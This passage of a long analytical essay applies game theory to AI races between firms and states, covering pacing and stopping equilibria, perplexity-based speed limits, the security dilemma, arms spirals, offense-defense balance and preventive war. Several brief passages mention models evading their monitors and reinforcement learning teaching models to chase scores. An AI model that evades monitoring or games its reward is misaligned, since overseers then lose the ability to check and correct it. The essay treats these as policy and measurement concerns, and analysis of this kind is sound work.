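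The limit of 0.61 doesn't mean seven months, because the model's time unit isn't necessarily a year. A discount rate of 3 per unit implies that firms value profit one unit away at only 5% of profit today. If they discounted at 10% a year, one unit would be 30 years. The important quantity is the lead a firm can build before anyone notices, which depends on how fast it is moving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that counting recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. If both racing and pacing were twice as fast, a firm that cheated would gain twice the lead in the same number of months of secrecy.

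Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a hidden model is harmless is also doubtful, because a company's own staff may use the model to build its successor. If hidden models were dangerous from the start, cheating would expose the firm to disaster sooner, but using them to speed up research could also give it a bigger lead.

### Stopping for good

Fudenberg and Koh's companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, examines how well firms can coordinate a permanent stop. Each firm advances at a fixed speed until it stops, and it can't start again. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends once both have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that if each firm sees the other's decision immediately, neither goes beyond the point at which a firm would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm that stops there knows that the other will see this and have no reason to continue.

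They then suppose that news of a stop arrives at random, at an average rate *ω*. In their example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at 0.25, the hazard is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. Stopping together is worth 10 times current profit, and racing forever only about 1.2 times. An endless race is an equilibrium if *ω* is below

*rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*) = 1/15,

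meaning that news takes more than 15 time units on average. With faster news, both firms stop eventually in every equilibrium. They may still delay, because each would like the other to stop first.

So far each firm has been sure that its rival is rational. If a firm fears that its rival would never stop, better monitoring can make things worse. This can happen, for example, when each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is rational.

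| Average delay before news of a stop | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 time units | Rational firms stop together at once, or everyone races forever |
| About 0.56 to 2.3 | Everyone races forever |
| Less than about 0.56 | Stopping first becomes worthwhile, so two rational firms may avoid an endless race |

When news is slow, a rational firm gains little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so the two firms can agree on a date and keep to it. When news is somewhat faster, each firm is tempted to let the date pass and wait for confirmation, so the agreement fails, but the news is still too slow for either to risk stopping first. When news is very fast, a firm can risk stopping first because a rational rival would respond almost at once. Even with instant news, the paper's bound allows up to a 30% chance that two rational firms with this little trust race forever.

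In this example, the harmful middle range disappears once each firm thinks its rival is more than about 12% likely to be rational. Such low trust is enough only because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If stopping together were worth less, the firms would need to trust each other more.

These results assume that stopping development removes the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology whose existing systems stay dangerous after development ends. A firm's decision to stop then depends on how fast the danger is growing, so a severe but constant danger gives it no reason to stop. Firms that already face a high risk of disaster have little left to protect. The result would also change if firms could resume development after a pause, because the threat to resume could support an earlier stop or prolong the race.

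### When waiting has no value

The preemption model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two states are close to deploying AGI, and the first to do so takes everything. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *q* the probability that the system is safe, *D* the loss that a disaster would cause each side, and *I* the cost of deployment. The side that deploys first expects

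*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*,

and the other expects −(1 − *q*)*D*. The disaster term cancels, so going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*q*. But deployment is worth more than nothing only when *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *q*)*D*)/*q*. Between these two values lies the suicide region mentioned earlier, where each side deploys although it expects to lose by doing so.

Suppose *q* is 0.7, *I* is 7 and *D* is 100. The suicide region runs from a prize of 10 to about 53. With a prize of 30, the first to deploy expects −16 and the other expects −30, so both race to be first, although each would get 0 if neither deployed. If *D* is 1,000, the lower limit stays at 10 but the upper limit rises to about 439, so a worse disaster widens the range of prizes for which racing leaves both worse off than if neither deployed.

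Waiting is normally valuable because more safety research makes the system more likely to work. The fear of losing removes that value here, since a side that waits expects its rival to deploy in the meantime. If a side also believes that its rival is less careful, then the worse a disaster would be, the *more* eager that side is to go first. If the rival's system has only a 0.6 chance of being safe, the advantage of going first in the example grows by 0.1 × 100 = 10, and a state would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing.

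All of this follows from the assumption that someone will deploy now whatever the other side does. The disaster cancels out of the calculation only because waiting can't prevent it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that holds back can lead its rival to hold back too, so the danger stays in the calculation, and a greater danger makes pacing easier. The two models therefore also disagree about warning shots, which are serious but survivable accidents. *Strategic Preemption* predicts that such an accident won't slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, an accident that convinced both firms that the hazard was 0.9 instead of 0.4 would make pacing possible.

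The two models also differ on monitoring. *Strategic Preemption* also predicts that verification can calm a race in its early stages, when a leader can see that its rival is far from ready. Near the end, however, it predicts that verification will intensify the race, because a state that sees its rival about to succeed may launch an unfinished system rather than lose everything. Fudenberg and Koh's firms never face that choice, because their profits grow gradually and there is no finish line. Which model fits better depends on whether AGI would bring a sudden and lasting victory, and on whether rivals could agree on a pace well before anyone was close to it.

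### Perplexity as a speed limit

Companies that wanted to coordinate their pace would need a shared measure of capability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Pachocki reported the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a very large body of text. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

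Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass a given level until they reach a concrete milestone showing that they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. They would then set the next limit. This resembles the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. Pachocki's limit would move in steps, and only when the safety work succeeds, so a company that wanted to go faster would have a reason to do more safety research. But a leader waiting at the limit would lose its lead as others caught up, as in the pacing equilibrium, so the company furthest ahead may be the least willing to sign.

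Pachocki listed several weaknesses of the measure. Companies test their models on different texts, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The measure doesn't correspond to any particular task, and nobody knows how low it can go. It also doesn't reflect progress outside pretraining, such as the step-by-step reasoning that has greatly improved recent models.

Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that pretraining performance would make a poor limit by itself. The main reason is that reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code, can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining score. According to the figures reported by the Chinese technology site IT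 Home in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's o3 had a log-perplexity of 0.902 and scored 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability, while GPT-4.5 had a better (lower) log-perplexity of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining could push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can itself teach models to chase scores. In terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that shifts its effort to whatever the limit doesn't cover is racing without its rivals' knowledge. They would notice only when its products came out, so a poor measure has much the same effect as a long lag.

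Kaplan would instead combine several checks, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and measurements of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic had already published some such figures in September. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, and safety work received 6% of the computing power used for research and development in one week of July. The first figure gives some indication of speed, but the second measures effort spent on safety, which a company could increase without its safety research advancing any faster.

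### Restraint that others can check

In the November 2026 essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can tell when the training starts, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. It also dismisses Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, arguing that one of them never will.

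Fudenberg and Koh's results support the first objection more than the second. A slowdown that rivals can't see gives them no reason to slow down too, so the company puts itself at a disadvantage without changing what they do. The slowdown might still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as better protection against theft of the model. By contrast, the theory would lead us to expect a conditional pledge from a company that prefers pacing but would lose by pacing alone. The pledge can work only if the company can find out whether the condition has been met and its rivals can check that it then keeps its word.

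For this reason, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from admitting outside evaluators who follow their internal research. An evaluator could shorten the lag by reporting how capable the hidden models were, without revealing how the company built them. METR's investigation at Anthropic partly did this, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, notes that OpenAI has also agreed to some form of embedded evaluation. But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions, including an analysis of what might slow progress down. Such redactions can protect trade secrets, but if they also hide how far ahead a company is, its rivals still have to guess. At moderate levels of danger, even a short period of guessing can make pacing fail.

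## When does one state's search for security threaten another?

Two states can begin an arms build-up even when neither wants anything from the other. If one acquires weapons only to be safe, the other can't be sure of that motive, so it arms too, and both end up poorer and no safer. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced it to the absence of any authority above the groups, which leaves each to protect itself. Since none can feel entirely secure, each keeps gathering power, which gives the others a reason to do the same.

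Homeowners can bar their windows without threatening their neighbors, but *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that states seldom have such options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its sea lanes open, but any such navy could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German navy would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Grey was right that Britain was exposed, but he overlooked the threat that the British navy posed to Germany's trade and colonies.

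Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. W. G. Nicholson reasoned in the memo that if both Britain and Russia built railways, Britain would have wasted money but be no worse off militarily, whereas if only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. He therefore favored building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build.

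### Jervis's two conditions

According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defense and whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

The first condition has two parts. One is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its neighbor spends on forces that could attack it. Suppose it must spend 50 cents. If one state adds $100 million of forces, its neighbor restores its own safety with $50 million, and the first state responds with $25 million. The responses keep shrinking, and the totals level off at about $133 million for the first state and $67 million for its neighbor. If offsetting each dollar costs $1.20 instead, the responses grow to $120 million, then $144 million, and keep increasing without limit.

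The other part is whether a state gains by striking first with the forces it already has. In 1914 the continental powers thought they would gain, so they hurried into war. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. At sea, where everyone knew what mines and submarines could do, each navy prepared to defend itself.

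The second condition matters because a peaceful state can reassure others only if its forces look different from an aggressor's. Fortresses can't cross a border, while heavy tanks and mobile artillery are especially useful for breaking through defenses. But the distinction often depends on the setting. When Egypt attacked Israel in 1973, it relied on anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover the battlefield. With nuclear weapons, fear of retaliation keeps the peace, so even defending one's own cities is threatening, as is the ability to hunt the other side's missile submarines.

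Jervis combined the two conditions into four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states arm, and may strike, as aggressors would. Europe before 1914 came close. | A dilemma remains, but states can be fairly safe without gravely endangering others. Most of history fits here. |
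| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can arm without threatening anyone and get warning of an attack, but aggression can still pay. | The safest case. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces. |

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that states don't always do worse as attack gets easier. In its model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do worst when attack has an intermediate advantage, because they need large forces to deter each other and any war is big. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and do little damage. From there, a modest shift toward defense could leave both states worse off. This conclusion depends on such wars doing little damage, which seems doubtful if war pushes both sides to deploy AI systems they can't control.

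### How a few aggressive states can make everyone arm

Jervis attributed arms spirals partly to leaders who don't understand them. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed that rational leaders can also end up in one, even if nearly all of them would prefer that nobody arm.

In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to buy new weapons. If neither does, both get 0. A state that arms pays a cost *c*, which only it knows. It gains *μ* if it is the only one to arm, and a state that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses *d*. If a state thinks its rival will arm with probability *p*, arming gives it (1 − *p*)*μ* − *c* and staying unarmed gives it −*pd*. So it arms when

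*c* < (1 − *p*)*μ* + *pd*.

Let *μ* be 0.5 and *d* be 9.5, and let *c* lie anywhere between 0 and 10 with equal likelihood. A state with a cost below 0.5 arms whatever its rival does, and only 5% of states are like this. But every other state knows they exist. Facing a 5% chance of an armed rival, a state with a cost of up to 0.95 will arm too, which brings the share to 9.5%. That raises the danger again, so the share climbs to 13.6%, and so on. It settles at a cutoff *c*\* where a state is indifferent, given that all states with lower costs arm. Since *p* is then *c*\*/10,

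*c*\* = 0.5 + 0.9*c*\*, which gives *c*\* = 5.

In the model, half of all states arm, though only 5% would arm whatever the other state did. Each state loses 3.5 on average, whereas both would have had a payoff of 0 if neither had armed.

Arming stops spreading at half of the states because another 5%, those with costs above 9.5, would rather be defenseless than pay for weapons. When costs are evenly distributed, as they are here, the share that arms is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share that would always arm and *b* is the share that never would. Small changes in the loss can therefore have large effects on the share that arms.

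| Loss from being the only unarmed state | Would always arm | Would never arm | Arm in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 50% | 9% |
| 9 | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| 9.5 | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 9.9 | 5% | 1% | 83% |
| 10 | 5% | 0% | 100% |

The original paper leaves out states that would never arm, because it assumes that *d* is larger than the highest possible cost. If costs are evenly spread, every state then arms, even if only one in a million is aggressive. In general, this result requires what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, which is that *d* times the probability of a cost below *c* is never less than *c*. The condition fails if states with low costs are rare enough. The chain of fear can then break early, and there is also an equilibrium in which some states stay unarmed.

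The spread of fear also requires both sides to be uncertain. Suppose *d* is 10 and one state's cost becomes public. If that cost is above 0.975, as it would be about 90% of the time, there is an equilibrium in which this state and 95% of its possible rivals stay unarmed. One state alone can therefore prevent an otherwise certain build-up by revealing its motives, but not by revealing how many weapons it has.

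### What talks can do

Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which talks help, even though nothing holds either side to its word and every state, peaceful or not, has a reason to sound peaceful so that its rival will disarm. States with the lowest costs of arming claim to be doves and then arm. States with high costs also claim to be doves, and mean it. Those in between, which mostly want to do whatever their rival does, call themselves hawks. If both states call themselves hawks, neither arms, because each has shown that it isn't one of the most aggressive states. If one claims to be a hawk and the other a dove, both arm. If both claim to be doves, a high-cost state stays unarmed, but its rival is sometimes a low-cost state that arms.

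Removing the hawks from the pool of apparent doves stops the fear from spreading, because sincere doves no longer have to worry about states only slightly more aggressive than themselves. The paper's equations give the following results when *d* is 12 and costs are again spread evenly from 0 to 10. Without talks, both sides would arm in every case.

| Would always arm | Neither arms after talks | Only one arms after talks |
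|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 27% |
| 1% | 63% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 12% |

Baliga and Sjöström stress that talks can make a build-up almost disappear when aggressive states are rare enough. In this example they must be very rare, because there is still a 15% chance that somebody arms when one state in a thousand is aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström also compare their types of state to historical ones. In 1912 Britain sincerely tried to avoid a naval race, but Germany rebuffed the attempt. In 1935 Hitler signed a naval agreement that he didn't intend to keep.

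None of this works in a prisoner's dilemma, so the value of talks about AI depends partly on whether governments prefer mutual restraint to racing while others hold back.

### Does AI favor attack or defense?

The answer may change as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, considered what happens when attacker and defender increase their investment together. In simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, increasing investment first helps the attacker and later the defender. At low levels of investment, the defender can't cover everything, and extra resources help the attacker exploit the gaps. At high levels, few gaps remain. Similarly, a wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one. France did not extend its fortified Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of cost,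 and Germany took advantage of this in 1940.

For example, suppose a program has 20 flaws. An attacker and a defender search with equal effort, so each has the same independent chance of finding any given flaw. The defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker succeeds if it finds at least one that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
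|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

Better AI on both sides would eventually favor the defender, but only after a long period in which the attacker nearly always gets in. The defender would do better if both sides used similar models, because the models would tend to find the same flaws.

All of this also depends on prompt repairs. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that the long-run advantage for defense depends on companies investing in it. Leading technology firms can be expected to do so, and some have begun. Organizations that use older systems and spend little may face attackers who use AI while their own defenses hardly change. A state whose hospitals and power companies are in this group could feel threatened by a rival's AI even if its own leading firms were almost impossible to breach.

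*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives a less hopeful result for defenders. In its model, an attacker's AI both strengthens its attacks and reduces the benefit of the defender's AI. The second effect is zero when the defender has no AI and grows as the defender invests in it. So even if a defender's first dollars achieve more than the attacker's, its later dollars may not. This need not contradict Garfinkel and Dafoe, because it concerns the effect of one more unit of investment, which can favor the attacker even while most attacks fail.

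Nuclear forces are a separate case. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a leak-proof missile defense possible. Either capability would be offensive in Jervis's sense because it would remove the fear of retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that missile defense probably doesn't follow the pattern of their other cases, but that defense against drone swarms might.

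AI has no single offense-defense balance. The term is also ambiguous, since people use it for the temptation to attack, the relative cost of each side's forces and the amount of damage an attack does. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that shifting the balance toward defense, whichever side it favors now, matters more than measuring it.

### Can an outsider tell what a model is for?

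An AI model is harder to identify as a weapon than a tank is, because a model that writes software for a bank can often also write software for an attack. Its purpose depends on the instructions and tools that its users give it, which they can change within hours. Satellite photographs can show a large data center, but not whether the models inside design medicines or weapons. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about which of them is ahead.

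Project Glasswing shows how close the defensive and offensive uses of AI can be. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through the project, Anthropic gave selected organizations access so that they could secure their own software. Finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing it and exploiting it.

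Such a program both reassures and alarms foreign governments. Repairs to widely used software protect foreign users who install them, and they remove vulnerabilities that the American government might have exploited. But the program also gives a powerful tool to organizations that foreign governments can't inspect, in a country whose intelligence agencies might gain access to it. Those governments may decide to build a similar tool. Restricting the model keeps it from criminals, but also from foreign defenders who would have used it to repair software.

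General-purpose AI therefore belongs, by Jervis's second condition, in the top row of his table, where offensive and defensive forces look alike. Some applications are easier to classify. For example, a program that only checks whether a computer has installed its updates is of little use to an attacker.

### When power is relative

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, states fear being weaker but do not value harm to their rivals for its own sake. Some governments may care more strongly about relative power and count a rival's loss as their own gain. A shared danger restrains such governments less.

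In the earlier stag hunt between two firms, racing alone left the racer with −1 (a gain of 5 minus an expected harm of 6) and its rival with −6, compared with 0 each from mutual restraint. Now suppose the players are states, and each subtracts a fraction *w* of its rival's payoff from its own. Racing alone is then worth −1 + 6*w*, which is above 0 once *w* exceeds one sixth. In general, with a gain of *g* and an expected harm of *h* to each side, such a state races against a restrained rival when

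*g* > (1 − *w*)*h*.

As *w* approaches 1, the shared harm drops out of the calculation and any gain is enough. Even a slight concern for relative power could therefore turn stable restraint into a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is weaker for disasters that would destroy both states, because neither would have any relative power left. A government that understood this would have no reason to discount the harm.

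Jervis's first condition helps explain where *w* comes from. When attack is easy, a rival's strength is a direct threat, and a state's survival depends on its relative power. When defense is far stronger than attack, a state can be indifferent to much of what its rival builds. Better defenses might therefore make governments care less about who leads in AI, except where they value leadership for its own sake.

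Reckless deployment can happen without this kind of rivalry. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling fast, while checking its work is limited by human time. Firms then have a reason to deploy systems that nobody has properly checked, because they keep the profits while the hidden risks spread to everyone. This is an ordinary externality, whereas a government that wanted its rival to suffer would count the spillover onto that rival as a benefit.

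### Real aims, and how to signal peaceful ones

Some rivalries come from conflicting aims rather than mistaken fear. Nazi Germany wanted conquest, and reassurance only gave it time to arm. Jervis himself came to doubt that the Cold War fit his theory, and according to the historian Gavin in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, he argued that the security dilemma did not cause it. The United States and China may likewise have aims in Asia, or for the world's political order, that would conflict even if each understood the other perfectly. If so, fear only partly explains why they compete over AI.

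The two diagnoses imply opposite policies, because conciliation calms a frightened rival but may encourage an ambitious one. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that the effect of toughness also depends on technology. When conflict brings small losses and moving first gives a large advantage, toughness on one side makes the other tougher. Otherwise, it makes the other side more likely to back down. Cyberattacks that bring small losses and work best by surprise seem closer to the first case, and a war between nuclear powers seems closer to the second.

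A state that wants only security can try to prove it. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who modeled the problem, concluded that a gesture can do this if it requires a sacrifice too large for an aggressor to accept but small enough for a peaceful state to risk. Suppose that a rival's trust is worth 4 to a peaceful state and 5 to an aggressor, which hopes to exploit it. If giving up a weapon useful mainly for attack means a loss of 1 for the peaceful state and 6 for the aggressor, only the peaceful state will do it. A friendly speech that means a loss of 0.1 for either state proves nothing, because both would make it. If disarming left the peaceful state so exposed that its loss rose to 5, neither would disarm.

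An imperfect signal can still help. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is peaceful. If all peaceful rivals would make a concession and half of the aggressive ones would bluff by making it too, then seeing the concession raises the estimate to 57%. That could be enough in RAND's stag hunt, where a country had to be about 53% sure of its rival's restraint, if peaceful rivals reliably hold back.

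Charles Glaser, another political scientist, has argued that states can signal their intentions by building defensive forces, limiting their own build-up or accepting arms control. This is easiest when both of Jervis's conditions are favorable, since the state then gives up little safety and others can see what it has chosen. Offensive realists, who think that states must assume the worst about each other, regard such signals as hopeless because they expect aggressors to send the same ones, as *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) explains. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) reports laboratory tests of Kydd's model that found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts, although the participants risked far less than a government does.

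With AI, the difficulty is finding a concession that would weaken an aggressor more than it would a peaceful state. One candidate is reporting software flaws so that they can be repaired. A government that reports a flaw can no longer count on using it, which matters most if it was planning an attack. But outsiders cannot see the flaws it keeps secret. A rival with a similar model could search the same software and check whether the flaws it found were eventually repaired. In the meantime, it would have to leave those flaws in its own systems or repair them without telling anyone.

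## Could an expected AI advantage make attack or sabotage rational?

A state that fears a rival's growing strength can arm itself or attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call the second choice preventive war. Such wars are puzzling because fighting destroys things both sides value. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why two states that foresee the damage don't agree in advance to roughly the terms the war would have produced.

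Suppose two states divide something worth 10. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of it and loses 1 in the war, so each expects 4. Both would do better with any division that gives each more than 4, such as 5 each. Fearon gave two main reasons why states might still fight.

One is private information. If one state thinks it has a 65% chance of winning and the other thinks its own chance is 60%, they will demand at least 5.5 and 5. That adds up to 10.5, which is more than there is to divide. In this example, no bargain is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 120%. The states could compare evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and some advantages disappear once a state reveals them. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its computer systems. The rival could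 hardly prove it had done so without helping its victim repair them. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same theory to a conflict between AI systems and people, and expects bargaining to fail in this way because AI capabilities are difficult to measure. The same difficulty could cause bargaining between states to fail.

The other reason is the commitment problem, which arises when a side can't make a promise that it will still have reason to keep later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced this problem to large, rapid shifts in power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Powell's article for the point that such a shift can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other.

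### A promise the stronger state would break

Now suppose the two states divide a value of 1 in every period. They value a unit received in the next period at 0.9 today, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The winner of a war would take the entire stream. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.5 and lose 1 in the fighting either way, so war now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to it.

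Tomorrow the rising state's chance of winning will increase to *p*′ and stay there. Fighting would then be worth 10(1 − *p*′) − 1, or 9 − 10*p*′, to the declining state, and the rising state has no reason to concede more than that. Even if the declining state gets everything today, peace is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × (9 − 10*p*′) = 9.1 − 9*p*′.

The declining state prefers war when this is less than 4, or when *p*′ is above 5.1/9 (about 0.57), so an expected rise from 50% to 57% is enough to make it prefer war.

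Suppose *p*′ is 0.8. The declining state expects 4 from war but can get at most 1.9 from peace. For peace to match war, the declining state would need all of the value today and a third of it in every later period. The rising state would willingly promise this, because it would still get 6, compared with 4 from war after subtracting its own war cost of 1. But both states know that the rising state, once strong, can cut the declining state's share to a tenth. The declining state therefore does better by fighting now, even though neither side is mistaken or wants war for its own sake.

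The threshold depends partly on the states' bargaining power in future negotiations. If they would split the savings from avoiding war evenly, the declining state would attack only if *p*′ exceeded 0.67.

### Speed, cost and doubt

A slower shift is much less dangerous. If the rising state's chance of winning climbs from 50% to 80% in five equal steps, it can avoid war by making large concessions during the climb. It gives up 94% of the value in the first period, then 88%, 82%, 76% and 70%, and only 10% in each period after that. If the same climb takes four steps, no concession in the first period can make up for the first step, so the declining state attacks. Whether it attacks depends on how much power shifts before the two sides can strike a new bargain. AI systems that rapidly improved their successors could compress several periods of change into one.

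Increasing the losses from war has little effect at first. If the declining state would lose 3 in the fighting instead of 1, the threshold rises only from 0.57 to 0.59, because the prospect of a larger loss also weakens the state's position in later bargaining. But if it would lose 4 or more, it never attacks, since it would do at least as well by taking everything now and getting nothing afterward. The losses from nuclear war would surely exceed that limit. A government would choose nuclear war only if it thought domination by a rival was about as bad as destruction, a view Patell and Guest consider possible.

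Doubt about the AI advantage also favors peace. Suppose the advantage would be total (*p*′ = 1) if it arrived, but the declining state would keep a position worth 4 if it didn't. That state would attack only if it thought the advantage was more than about 17% likely. Patell and Guest write that America's adversaries may doubt that AI can bring a decisive advantage at all, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use one to threaten their survival. A government that gave each of these a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones were true, would put the combined danger at 12.5% and hold back. At 60% each, the combined danger would be about 22%, and it would attack. Modest changes in several beliefs at once could therefore end the peace.

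### The state that already has AGI

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for preventive war and concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms. They thought an attack was more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

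The state without AGI has more to fear, but a state with a monopoly is also a declining state if it expects its rival to catch up. Repeating the calculation above for states that start with different chances of winning, each with a war cost of 1, gives the following thresholds.

| Declining state's chance of winning today | Smallest expected drop that makes it attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 percentage points |
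| 70% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 6.7 |
| 30% | 8.9 |

A state that would almost certainly win today has a lot to lose by waiting, and its rival can't offer it much more than it could already take by force. A weak state would get little from war, so one period of generous concessions can compensate it for a larger decline. But the prospect of losing an advantage doesn't always lead to war. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union to preserve the nuclear monopoly it held from 1945 to 1949.

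RAND's framework has four main variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, the losses the attacker would suffer, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The example assumes that a victory settles the contest permanently, but an attack on an AI project might only delay it. The attacker would then suffer the same losses for a temporary gain.

Beliefs about AI affect nearly all of these variables. RAND's researchers found that the odds of an attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially one that arrives quickly and lasts. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, leaders may think they have time to catch up. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI could become may make leaders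 more willing to attack, although Clark notes that most people would find it crazy not to tell them.

RAND has some indirect evidence on this from exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. An aggressive response isn't necessarily an attack, and people in an exercise don't face real consequences.

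Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that preventive war is likely. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's program, and a government seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might lead a government to do the same. An AI race could also make an existing dispute more dangerous. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a crisis there would put the AI balance at stake even if AI had not caused it.

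In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, which supports the same conclusion. If a state that falls behind in AI can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, its rival can't reduce it to almost nothing, and *p*′ stays well below 1.

### Making a promise of restraint believable

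A rising state could prevent the war in the example if it could make binding promises about its future conduct. Patell and Guest explore how the United States might commit not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it acquired AI that would let it do so easily. They argue that this commitment would serve America's own interest, because a preventive war would harm it badly even if it won.

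With *p*′ at 0.8, the declining state needs to be promised about 3.3 from tomorrow on, but the rising state could then force it to accept 1. The rising state would therefore gain about 2.3 by breaking its promise, nearly a quarter of everything at stake, so the promise is believable only if the penalty for breaking it is larger than that. Damage to the rising state's reputation is unlikely to be enough. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when the United States benefited. Foreign governments would also find it hard to punish a country that no longer needed them.

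The size of the gain also makes the peaceful gestures that Kydd studied less convincing. A state that hoped to exploit a decisive advantage later could accept almost any sacrifice now, so it could copy whatever a peaceful state did. Even a sincere government may leave office, or change its aims once it has overwhelming power. Patell and Guest therefore consider steps that would make domination difficult or impossible instead of only increasing the sacrifice it requires, though some of these steps depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

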